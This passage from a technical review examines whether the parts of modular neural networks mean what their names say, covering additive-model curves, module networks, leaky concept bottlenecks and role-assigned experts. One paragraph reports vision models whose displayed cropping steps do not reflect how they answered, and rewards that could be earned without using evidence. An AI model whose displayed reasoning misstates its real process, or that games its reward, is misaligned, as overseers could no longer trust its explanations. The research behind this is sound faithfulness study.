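| Rain tomorrow (accuracy) | 85.2% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 84.7% |

FocusLearn beat the plain additive model on every task. How it compares with the less readable models is less certain. The LSTM scored 50% on the EEG task, which is chance, so it apparently learned nothing. On hearing-aid use, XGBoost ranks last by one error measure and first by another. The paper also reports that using all 21 weather features gave less than half the accuracy of using ten. That is below 43% on a yes-or-no question, worse than chance, which suggests that training failed, not that the other eleven features were harmful.

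Once training ends, the model uses the same ten features for every input, and their ten curves account for the whole score. So although the selection step sees every feature, it does not hide the reasoning behind a single prediction as a gate can. The curves do not explain why the model uses those ten features. A recurrent network and an attention layer chose them by reading all the features together, and the attention weights are the only account of that choice. The finished curves give reason to doubt that those weights measure importance, because seven of the ten selected electrodes contributed almost nothing to the EEG predictions, and ozone, rainfall and the hour of the day contributed almost nothing to the pollution forecasts.

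The paper's abstract describes the modules as trained "in parallel and independently", but its method section describes training them jointly, on the error of their sum. Although each curve uses only its own feature when the model makes a prediction, its shape depends on the other features, because each module was adjusted during training to what the others already contributed. In the hearing-aid model, the curve for sound level was nearly flat, but two other features, the signal-to-noise ratio and a measure of how much the sound fluctuates, are calculated from sound level. The flat curve therefore doesn't show that loudness is irrelevant to how long people wear their hearing aids.

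### Different curves can give the same predictions

Suppose two features in a credit model always have the same value, and for one applicant x₁ = x₂ = 2. Two additive models give identical predictions for everyone in the data:

| Model | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − x₂ | +6 | −2 | 4 |
| x₁ + x₂ | +2 | +2 | 4 |

A lender using the first model would tell the applicant that the second feature counted against them, while a lender using the second model would say it counted in their favour. Centring the curves doesn't remove this disagreement. If both features average 1, the constant becomes 2 in both models, and the credits become +3 and −1 in the first and +1 and +1 in the second.

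This is called concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the existence of functions g₁, g₂, …, not all zero, whose sum is constant across the data. Adding such functions to a model's curves doesn't change its predictions on those data. In the example, adding 2x₁ and −2x₂ turns the second model into the first. Concurvity can occur even when the features are uncorrelated. If x₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative and x₂ is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, but a flexible module can compute |x₁| and so duplicate x₂.

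Both lenders described their own model correctly, so the curves are still faithful under concurvity. But concurvity means that the data didn't determine the curves, and that retraining from different random starting weights could reverse the explanation the applicant gets. The models also give different predictions when the features no longer move together. For a new applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the first predicts 6 and the second predicts 2.

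Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, so more data can help. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes concurvity in the population from concurvity in the sample. In the population, it means that one input is fully determined by another, so no amount of data would identify the curves. Concurvity in the sample occurs when the modules are flexible enough to match each other on the training cases. A larger sample may remove it, but the size needed grows with the flexibility of the modules, and neural networks are very flexible. Even without exact concurvity, stronger dependence between inputs makes their terms harder to separate.

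Training each module alone would stop the modules from shifting contributions between one another, but it would make their sum much less accurate. In the example, a network that sees only x₁ would learn 2x₁, because that predicts perfectly, and a network that sees only x₂ would learn 2x₂. Their sum for our applicant is 8, twice the right answer. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, trained networks separately on California house prices, then fitted a weight for each one to correct the double counting. The mean squared error was 0.499, barely better than a straight-line model, compared with 0.388 for modules trained together. Joint training makes the sum accurate, but it also means that one curve can't be interpreted without knowing which other features were in the model.

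### A penalty on correlated curves

Siems and colleagues proposed a way to choose among the equivalent sets of curves during training. They take the correlation between the outputs of every pair of modules, average the absolute values, multiply by a strength λ, and add the result to the training error. When x₁ and x₂ are identical, any two sloping straight lines are perfectly correlated, so the penalty favours models in which one line is flat and the prediction is 2x₁ alone or 2x₂ alone. The credits are then +4 and 0, or 0 and +4. The model is easier to read because contributions no longer cancel, but the data still don't determine which feature should get the credit.

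Their experiments show the same thing. They generated data in which only the first of two features mattered and trained each version of the model from 40 random starts. When the features were identical, unpenalised models used both, while penalised models used one or the other. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, penalised models used the first feature more often than the second. When the features were independent, the penalty changed almost nothing.

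On California house prices, they trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without. With a penalty of roughly this strength, the average correlation between curves fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, and the typical error on test data rose about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. The curves for the number of households and for population largely cancelled each other out in the unpenalised models, but both were small with the penalty. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed.

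Siems and colleagues also measured each feature's importance as the average distance of its curve from the curve's mean. Importances generally varied less between random starts under the penalty. But for correlated pairs, such as longitude and latitude, they split into two clusters, because each model relied on one feature in the pair and made little use of the other. Someone who trains only one penalised model can't see from its curves that another start might have produced a model that relied on the other feature.

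### When several models are equally good

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue that even a clean way of choosing one set of curves doesn't solve the problem. They used artificial data with seven features, of which only the first, fifth and sixth directly determined the outcome. The fifth was the square of the third plus a little noise. A neural additive model given the three correct features had an error of 0.528 on test data. With the third feature in place of the fifth, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. An analyst who got the second model would see a clear curve for the third feature, which has no direct effect on the outcome.

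They also object to correlation as the thing to penalise. Correlation measures only straight-line dependence, so two curves can be uncorrelated while one still largely determines the other. They fitted additive models to

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂,

with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. A stronger penalty made the curves less correlated, but they remained dependent in a non-linear way, and Zhang and colleagues judged the separate contribution of each feature still hard to make out. They suggest penalising a measure that also detects non-linear dependence. That wouldn't restore everything in this case, since the minimum of two features is an interaction and no pair of curves can reproduce it.

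Whether one model is enough depends on what the user needs it for. Zhang and colleagues accept that one well-determined model may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need to know how the model will behave. This applies to a lender who has to explain a refusal, because the decision was based on the curves of the model in use. For someone who wants to learn what makes borrowers default, a single model is unsafe, and they recommend showing experts several models with similar error. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) offers a tool for browsing and modifying the curves of many nearly equally accurate models. It acknowledges that there are many possible sets of features and that it isn't clear how a person could take them all in.

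### Making an ordinary network additive

Additive models usually rule out interactions by giving each module only one feature. Di Cecco instead trains an ordinary dense network, in which every feature can affect every hidden unit, and penalises the interactions it learns. Computing the penalty starts by swapping the value of one feature between two training cases. The network's predictions for the two original and two swapped cases give the four-point interaction between that feature and all the others together. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the average square of this interaction. The interaction is zero for every feature and every possible pair of cases only if the network is a sum of one-feature functions.

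On California house prices, a small penalty (λ = 0.1) removed 91% of the measured interaction while raising the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378, so most of the joint effects the network had learned added little accuracy. The remaining interaction mattered more. The strongest penalty reduced interaction by nearly four orders of magnitude but raised the error to 0.470. Even then, the network was only nearly additive, so its curves described it approximately.

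The experiment is also relevant to a common way of explaining dense networks, which is to vary one feature, hold the others at their averages and plot the prediction. For median income and the age of houses, Di Cecco got the same curve with or without the penalty. For latitude and longitude, the curve kept changing shape until λ was about 10. Without the penalty, the latitude and longitude plots depended on the values chosen for the other features, so they didn't show the effect of either feature alone.

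Di Cecco then asked whether different ways of fitting an exactly additive model lead to the same curves. There were four:

- a neural additive model;
- backfitting, which repeatedly refits one curve to whatever the others leave unexplained;
- a single network questioned about one feature at a time, with the responses added;
- boosted trees with only one test each, which makes every tree a function of one feature.

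The curves for median income overlapped along their whole length when plotted together. The curves for house age, latitude and longitude overlapped wherever data were plentiful but separated at extreme values, where there were only a handful of districts.

This is the best evidence that the curves of an additive model can reflect the data rather than the fitting method, though it is weaker for correlated features. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8 in these data, so the sum of their two curves is well determined but the individual curves aren't. Di Cecco grants that the procedures may agree there partly because they are all biased towards smooth curves. Siems and colleagues, however, trained one kind of model 60 times on the same housing data and found that the importances of latitude and longitude shifted from run to run. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries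 Real?* (2026), which studies interactions in time series, treats instability across independent fits as the characteristic sign that the data don't determine an answer. Agreement between fits doesn't show that the data do determine one, since methods with the same biases can agree on something the data leave open.

### What a sum of curves loses

Neural additive models can't represent interactions, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, show what happens when the data contain one. In their artificial dataset, x₁ lies between 0 and 1, x₂ is either −1 or 1, and the outcome is on average

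x₁ − ½ + x₂ sin(4πx₁).

Changing the second feature turns the wave upside down. An additive model must use the same curve of x₁ for both groups, so the waves cancel and leave nearly the straight line x₁ − ½. At x₁ = ⅛, the true average is 0.625 for one group and −1.375 for the other, while the line gives −0.375, which is off by 1 for both. The model's curve still describes the model exactly, but a reader who took it as a description of the data would conclude that the outcome rises gently with x₁, which is true of neither group.

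The house-price model of Agarwal and colleagues is a milder case. Its longitude curve jumps near 122.5° west, where San Francisco lies. But Redding, some 300 kilometres to the north, is at almost the same longitude, so the model adds the same amount there. The latitude curve can offset this only by lowering the predicted price of every district at Redding's latitude.

How much accuracy a model loses by being restricted to a sum of one-feature networks varies widely. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no loss in predicting deaths in intensive care and card fraud, but on house prices their model's error was 0.562, against 0.492 for an unrestricted network. Di Cecco's neural additive models had about a third more squared error than a dense network on house prices. On three of six datasets, however, the best exactly additive model beat the dense network, and it halved the error in predicting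 the strength of concrete. In small samples, a dense network can fit interactions that are only noise. On two groups of patients, with 303 and 768 cases, every additive model Di Cecco tried predicted disease better than the dense network.

The usual repair is to add terms for pairs of features. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, this lowered the neural additive model's error on house prices from 0.572 to 0.492, about level with an ordinary network's 0.501. The reader then has more to look at: eight features have 28 possible pairs, each needing a surface instead of a curve. The split between curves and surfaces is also open to choice. The product x₁x₂ can stand as a single pair term with no curves at all, or as

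(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + x₂ − 1,

which has a rising line for each feature. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that such decompositions are under-determined until someone adds a criterion, for instance one that moves as much as possible out of the pair terms.

Xiong and colleagues' own model keeps one contribution per feature but lets it vary with the other features. Each feature has its own small mixture of experts, whose gate takes all the features as input. The error on house prices fell to 0.451, close to the 0.443 of boosted trees. A penalty on disagreement among a feature's experts pushes the model back towards a plain sum. Xiong and colleagues say the model needs only one component per feature to explain, and they plot the highest and lowest contribution that a feature's experts could make at each value. That count is generous, because the gate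 is now part of the explanation too. In the example with the inverted wave, the plot at x₁ = ⅛ should span about two units, and a reader can't tell from x₁ alone where in that range a given case falls.

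## Do modules do the jobs their designers gave them?

A module that reads only one feature can safely be named after that feature, because it has no other input. In many other modular designs, each module receives a rich input, such as a whole picture, and is named after an operation or an idea, such as "find the dogs" or "bone spurs". Whether the module computes what its name describes then depends on training. Researchers have compared modules' names with their behaviour in networks that run a program of named modules, networks that predict named concepts before the answer, and mixtures of experts with assigned roles.

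### Programs made of modules

A neural module network turns a sentence or question into a small program and runs it with trained modules. For "all the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

The program runs from the inside out. The `find` module marks the dogs in the picture, and `filter` keeps the black ones. The `count` module runs once on all the dogs and once on the black dogs, and `equal` compares the two numbers. If the picture shows two dogs and only one is black, the counts are 2 and 1, so the answer is "false".

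Training usually scores only the answer, so the program can look like a complete explanation of the answer without describing what the modules actually do. For the sentence "there is one black dog", suppose find marks only the black dogs instead of all dogs, and filter passes on whatever it receives. The count is always right, even though find is doing filter's job and filter does nothing.

Hu and colleagues had suspected that the steps of their clearest network were unfaithful. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested for unfaithfulness directly in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) by comparing each module's output with what a person would expect from its name. They call this agreement module-wise faithfulness. Annotators marked the correct module outputs for 536 examples from NLVR2, where a system judges whether a sentence about two images is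 true, and for 215 examples from DROP, which asks questions about a passage of text.

In the image network, an object detector first proposes boxes around possible objects. Each module then gives every box a probability and selects those above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match the annotators' boxes, recall is the share of the annotators' boxes that the module found, and F1 combines the two into a score with a maximum of 1. The detector sometimes proposes no suitable box, so even perfect modules could reach an F1 of only 0.89. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct program for every sentence, so a badly chosen program can't be the cause of a low score.

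| Image network | Correct answers | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count is a very small network | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small count, inputs without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small count, find and filter pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The version with the flexible count module was almost as accurate as the non-modular network it was built on, which answered 71.7% correctly. Its module outputs were nearly useless as an explanation. In one case, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the count module still produced the right number, three.

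### Why the modules drifted from their names

The flexible count module received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities. It could therefore detect black dogs itself, so training did little to make find and filter detect them. Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with a plain sum of the probabilities, which can be right only if the earlier modules give sensible probabilities. But the sum counts one dog as two if two boxes overlap on it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one dog even if the image contains none. A compromise with fewer than 300 parameters learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes but doesn't receive the visual features. It lost less accuracy than the sum did and was just as faithful.

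A second cause is a missing module. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, the text network runs find-max-num(find[touchdown]). If the designer leaves out find-max-num, the program becomes find[touchdown], and find can produce the right answer only by selecting the longest touchdown instead of all of them. Supplying a module for every basic operation prevents this. Leaving out any module that can do the whole task alone also helps. The text network had such a module, extract-answer, which picks an answer straight from the passage. Whenever a program consisted only of extract-answer, the more readable modules got no training.

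The third cause is that a module's input may already contain the result of another module's work. Current language networks compute each word's vector from the whole sentence, so in "red car" the vector for "car" may also carry "red". The find[car] module may then select only red cars, which leaves filter[red] nothing to remove. The remedy is to blank out the other words before computing the vector. In one example, find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because its input also carried "eating" from the phrase "eating llamas" in the sentence. When the other words were blanked out, it selected the right boxes.

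These changes make it harder for modules to do each other's jobs, but none of them trains a module on the correct output. Subramanian and colleagues therefore also pretrained the find and filter modules on simpler questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", for which the positions of the objects were known. Combining this pretraining with the small count module and the context-free inputs gave the best F1 score, 0.47, but lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

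That is still only about half the ceiling, and scores vary widely between objects. Find scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the dataset, and 0.05 on safety pins. Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement, because annotators can't easily draw a box around water or grass.

### The same test on text

In the text network, each module spreads probability over the words or numbers in the passage. The faithfulness score here is an error, so lower is better. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the module assigns to each correct stretch of text. With natural logarithms, a module that assigns half its probability to the only correct stretch has an error of 0.7, and one that assigns it 1% has an error of 4.6.

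| Text network | Answer score | Module error |
|---|---|---|
| No programs in training, with extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No programs in training, without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Some programs in training | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Some programs, plus a signal on module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Some programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

The extra training signal reduced the modules' error by over 40% without lowering accuracy. The signal came from rough rules that picked out the numbers and dates certain modules should find, but it also improved modules that weren't trained on it directly, including `find` and `filter`. Removing the `extract-answer` module also improved faithfulness, but it lowered the answer score by 2.7 points.

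The evidence on missing modules is less clear. Subramanian and colleagues report that leaving out the sorting and comparison modules made the network much less faithful. The reduced network's error was 8.4, compared with 6.5 for the full network with the extra signal and 11.2 for the full network without it. The result therefore supports their point only if the reduced network also had the extra signal.

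On images, the network with the least faithful modules tended to cope best with new combinations of the modules' jobs, although faithful modules might be expected to help. The researchers tested three networks on programs longer than any in training, programs with more filter steps, and programs that combined two modules never seen together. On text, they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than". The signal on module outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3, but it also gave the network additional information about numbers and dates, so this large gain can't be attributed to faithfulness alone.

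### From trained modules to tools

These results are from 2020, when researchers trained the modules of such networks together on one task. Later systems more often have a large pretrained model write a program or call tools. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) tested ViperGPT, which answers questions about pictures by writing Python programs that call five modules. One of them, the general question-answering model BLIP-2, often did better alone than the whole system or accounted for most of its performance. Yet the system kept 84–87% of its performance without BLIP-2. Testing a module alone and testing the system without it therefore give very different impressions of how much the module matters. The same problem arises with votes and other non-linear combiners.

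Some more recent models look at a picture, crop part of it with a tool, and look again. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large pictures, and used GPT-4o to judge whether any of the crops contained the object in question. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. For the other correct answers, the displayed steps can't be how the model got the answer right.

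The crop tool is ordinary code and always performs the crop. The failure here is in the link between the crop and the answer, since the model may not use even a relevant crop. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which corrupting the intermediate images left answers almost unchanged, and another in which removing them barely affected performance.

Both papers attribute the problem to training rewards that depend on the final answer and sometimes add a bonus for using any tool. Hou and colleagues instead reward each tool output that contains evidence relevant to the question. Wang and colleagues scale the bonus by the share of tool calls that were helpful. Their model also judges whether each crop is helpful, discards those that aren't, and reads its judgment before continuing. Both report much more relevant tool use at competitive accuracy. As in 2020, giving the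 intermediate step its own training signal helped. But these rewards depend only on whether the evidence is relevant, so a model could still earn them without using that evidence.

### Concepts that carry more than their labels

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the model predicts the severity of arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs. One network often computes all the concepts, so strictly they are named outputs, not separate modules. The second stage still combines them as it would combine module outputs, and a doctor who sees "bone spurs: yes" relies on that name as they would rely on a module's name. The doctor can also correct a wrong concept and see how the prediction changes, which is called an intervention.

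The true label of a concept is usually yes or no, but most of these models pass on a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the output for bone spurs is 0.97 in mild cases of arthritis and 0.91 in severe ones. Both count as a correct "yes", but the second stage can use the difference. Researchers call it leakage when the output carries information about the answer that the concept itself doesn't contain.

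*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives an early demonstration. Its model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A model that used only those values would be right 50% of the time, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

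Joint training can't explain this, because the researchers trained the concept outputs first, without the odd-or-even task, and kept them fixed while training the second stage. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also indicates where the image lies among the rest of the data. The output for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

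Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, because it depends only on which side of a threshold the output falls. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a true concept c, its predicted value ĉ and the answer y, their score is

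max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. If the true concept removes 20% of that uncertainty and the predicted value removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3.

Researchers compared two models that classify pictures of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly, but one had been trained with a tenth of the other's weight on concept errors. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with the higher weight still got every answer right, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The second stage of the lower-weight model had learned to use something other than the concepts, so a user who corrected its concepts would have made its predictions worse.

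The effect can be large. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six concept bottleneck models on PartImageNet, a dataset that labels parts of objects in photographs. The dataset has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, so many classes are hard to tell apart just by which parts are present. A model given the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy.

| Model on PartImageNet | Concept accuracy | Accuracy on the 158 classes |
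|---|---|---|
| True concepts | – | about 12% |
| Models that pass on yes or no | 98% | 9–10% |
| Models that pass on richer values | 98–99% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | – | 77% |

The models with richer values did well on the two usual measures. They predicted the concepts almost perfectly and were almost as accurate as an ordinary network. But the yes-or-no content of their concepts can account for only about 12 points of that accuracy, so an explanation that lists the concepts would leave out most of what determined the prediction.

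### What makes concepts leak

Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when training put little weight on the concepts, when the output format could carry more information than the labels, when the set of concepts was incomplete, and when the second stage was too simple. Mahinpei and colleagues tested an incomplete set on artificial data in which the answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts are true. A model with outputs for only two of the concepts ranked cases almost perfectly (0.999, where 0.5 is chance), while a network given the true values of those two scored 0.875. Each of the model's two outputs also carried some information about the third concept.

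A linear combiner in the second stage makes each module's share of the score exact. But if the answer depends on the concepts jointly, a linear combiner can't represent that, and training tends to move the missing interaction into the concept outputs. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine such comparisons. The shares are still exact when this happens, but the concept outputs no longer match their names. This is the reverse of the problem in the image networks of Subramanian and colleagues, where the later module was too powerful and took over the earlier modules' work.

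Passing on only a yes or no for each concept stops nearly all measured leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to limit information. It isn't a complete safeguard, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about the data. The loss of accuracy depends on the concepts. The yes-or-no models of Alshami and colleagues reached 72–73% accuracy on bird photographs with detailed labels, against 73% for an ordinary network, but were nearly useless on PartImageNet.

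Some designs add unnamed outputs beside the concepts to carry information the concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing the second stage of such a model to use only the concepts can make it much less accurate. This is a reason to allow the extra information, but an explanation must then account for the unnamed outputs too.

Even when a concept doesn't leak, the model may not compute it from the feature it names. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Alshami and colleagues tested bird-recognition models on artificial images with one attribute, such as a colour, swapped for another. The models recognised the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, although their concept accuracy on ordinary photographs was mostly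 95–96%. This is probably because they had learned which attributes go with each species. Such a model can recognise a crow and report "black wings" without checking the colour of the wings.

### Experts with assigned roles

Designers can also assign each expert in a mixture of experts a role in advance. *I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) does this for predictions that draw on several kinds of data, called modalities. In the paper's example, a network predicts a film's genres from its poster and a plot summary. The poster alone may show that it is a horror film, which is unique information. A blurry figure on the poster and a sorcerer in the plot each suggest fantasy, which is redundant information. Recognising a drama may require the poster and summary together, which is synergy. The network has one expert for the unique information in each modality, one for redundancy and one for synergy.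 A gate weights their predictions and adds them.

All the experts receive all the modalities, so only training separates their roles. In addition to the complete input, the network processes versions in which random numbers replace one modality. For classification, the role losses then compare each expert's outputs:

- The poster expert's output should stay similar when random numbers replace the plot, and change when they replace the poster.
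- The redundancy expert's output should stay similar whichever modality is replaced. Its loss is the average of 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine similarity between the outputs with and without the replacement.
- The synergy expert's output should change whichever modality is replaced. Its loss is the average cosine similarity itself.

These losses specify only what an expert reacts to, so an expert can satisfy them without doing the job its name suggests. Suppose the synergy expert gives two classes the scores s and −s, where s is a plain sum. Each modality adds 1 to s when it is intact and −2 when random numbers replace it. Then s is 2 with both intact, −1 with one replaced, and −4 with both replaced. Replacing either modality flips the sign of both scores, which is the best possible result on the synergy loss. But the four-point interaction is 2 − (−1) − (−1) + (−4) = 0, so the expert computes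 no interaction between the modalities.

Xin and colleagues support their design mainly by reporting its accuracy and how often its experts disagree. Removing the role losses lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on a dataset about Alzheimer's disease and by 0.6 points on a dataset of app screens. The experts were not unanimous in 60% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. These results show that the losses changed the experts and that the experts differ, but the differences could be unrelated to their roles.

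### Does separating the experts make explanations more faithful?

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, suspected that experts with different roles often compute much the same thing, since they share their inputs and train on the same task. They took a version of the I2MoE design that keeps individual input features separate, and added a penalty on overlap between the experts' internal vectors. They tried three penalties:

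- Rep-Cos penalises two experts whose vectors for the same input point in similar or opposite directions.
- Rep-CKA compares how two experts arrange a whole batch of inputs relative to one another. It ignores rotations and changes of scale.
- Rep-Barlow penalises correlation between each number in one expert's vector and the differently placed numbers in the other's.

A lower penalty doesn't always mean the experts are more distinct. Training can lower Rep-Cos without changing what an expert computes, by rotating the expert's vectors and undoing the rotation in its final layer. Rep-Barlow ignores correlation between numbers in the same position, so two identical experts would get no penalty if the numbers within each vector were uncorrelated.

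Kim and colleagues measured faithfulness by using an attribution method to rank the input features by their apparent importance to a prediction, then removing features to test the ranking. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's score when average values replace the top-ranked features. Sufficiency is the drop when average values replace all the other features instead. If the score is 0.9 for the full input, 0.5 without the top features and 0.8 with only the top features, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.1. A faithful ranking should give high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

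The researchers averaged each measure over the top 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of features. The table shows how much better the ranking did than randomly chosen features, so higher is better for both measures. The datasets are ENRICO (predicting types of app screen using screenshots and wireframes), MIMIC-IV (predicting deaths of hospital patients using laboratory results, notes and diagnostic codes) and MMIMDb (predicting film genres using posters and plots). Each figure is the mean of three training runs, with the standard deviation.

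| Dataset and measure | No penalty | Rep-Cos | Rep-CKA | Rep-Barlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENRICO, comprehensiveness | 13.2 ± 2.9 | 22.4 ± 4.6 | 29.1 ± 11.4 | 22.7 ± 8.8 |
| ENRICO, sufficiency | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 23.0 ± 5.7 | 16.2 ± 10.4 | 19.8 ± 7.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, comprehensiveness | 3.3 ± 1.4 | 5.6 ± 4.0 | 8.8 ± 3.0 | 5.3 ± 1.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, sufficiency | 3.8 ± 2.2 | 5.5 ± 3.3 | 8.4 ± 3.3 | 4.7 ± 2.1 |
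| MMIMDb, comprehensiveness | 20.4 ± 2.6 | 27.1 ± 4.9 | 24.7 ± 1.2 | 24.8 ± 2.8 |
| MMIMDb, sufficiency | 23.9 ± 2.7 | 26.2 ± 2.2 | 26.5 ± 0.8 | 26.1 ± 1.3 |

Every penalty improved both measures on every dataset, and predictive performance hardly changed. However, several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and the way the researchers chose the strength of each penalty favoured the penalised networks. They tried 18 strengths, discarded any that lowered performance on validation data by more than two points, and kept the one with the best comprehensiveness result on those data. They were therefore comparing the best of up to 18 settings for each penalty with a single setting of the unpenalised design. Reporting results on separate test data, as they did, does not fully remove this advantage, because a network that is unusually good by luck will tend to do well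 on both validation and test data.

Rep-Cos on MIMIC-IV and Rep-CKA on MMIMDb both used a penalty strength of 0.0001. Neither penalty can exceed 1 before scaling, so each added at most 0.0001 to the training loss, and it is hard to see how that could account for the whole improvement. The evidence that the penalty caused the improvement is stronger on ENRICO, where Rep-CKA had a strength of 0.2 and reduced the average overlap between experts from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

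Kim and colleagues also trained the ENRICO network without the role losses. With neither roles nor a penalty, it scored 16.5 on comprehensiveness and 13.5 on sufficiency, compared with 13.2 and 8.8 with roles alone. Roles alone therefore did not improve faithfulness and may have reduced it. The Rep-CKA penalty without roles gave 17.5 and 10.0, and combining it with roles gave 29.1 and 16.2. The penalty also helped a mixture of experts with no assigned roles.

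Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a ranking of features for the whole network, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the synergy expert handles synergy. For a more direct test, the researchers generated artificial tasks that required only one kind of information and recorded how much weight the gate gave to the matching expert. Equal weighting would give each of the four experts 25%.

| Information the task requires | Weight on the matching expert, no penalty | With Rep-CKA |
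|---|---|---|
| Unique to the first modality | 30.7% | 41.6% |
| Unique to the second modality | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| Synergy | 16.1% | 27.0% |
| Redundancy | 26.2% | 39.6% |

Without the penalty, the synergy expert got less weight on pure synergy tasks than it would have if the gate's weights had not depended on the input. With the penalty, the matching expert got more weight on every task, but still less than half. Someone who expected the expert labeled "synergy" to decide synergy tasks would therefore be wrong with or without the penalty.

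### Names, training signals and accuracy

In all these networks, the training signal constrained each module less than its name implied. Training only on correct answers lets the find and filter modules divide their work in any way that gives the right count. A concept label determines which side of a threshold an output should fall on, but the exact value can still encode other information. A role loss determines which inputs an expert should react to, but not what it should compute from them.

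High accuracy doesn't ensure that modules do their intended jobs, and choosing a model by accuracy can make the mismatch worse. The most accurate of the image module networks had the least faithful modules, and on PartImageNet the accurate bottleneck models were the ones whose concepts leaked. The two models of 3D shapes were equally accurate, and the difference between them showed only when their concepts were replaced with the true ones.

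Making modules do the jobs they were named for did not lower accuracy in the text network with the extra signal, but it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points in the image network and by over 60 points on PartImageNet. The loss was largest where the named concepts didn't contain enough information for the task, so a large loss can be a warning that the chosen concepts leave out information needed for the prediction.

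## When modules divide the work themselves, can people name the parts?

The designers of many modular networks build separate branches or add a gate without assigning roles, train the whole network on the final answer, and then look at what each part does. They name the parts from what they observe, so the names can't conflict with a planned role, but training may produce parts that no short description fits.

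### Branches in image networks

A branch is a sequence of layers that receives nothing from parallel layers until their outputs are combined. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Its engineers split the first two layers into two branches so that training could run on two processors. In the first layer, one branch developed black-and-white edge filters and the other developed filters for broad areas of colour. The same division appeared when researchers retrained AlexNet, gave other networks two branches in their first layers, or trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

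InceptionV1, a later classifier, has nine blocks of four branches each, and every block concatenates its branches' outputs. The branch with the largest filters, which cover 5 × 5 positions, is usually the smallest. In one early layer, this branch has 32 of the 256 neurons, including all 9 that distinguish black-and-white from colour. In the next layer, it has 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 that detect curves and related shapes, such as circles and spirals. If these neurons were spread across the branches at random, the chance of the first result would be below 1 in 100 million, and of the second below 1 in 10²⁰.

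These counts show where the features are but don't fully describe the branches. The second branch also has many detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur, some of which share components with curves. The name "the curve branch" would describe less than a third of its neurons.

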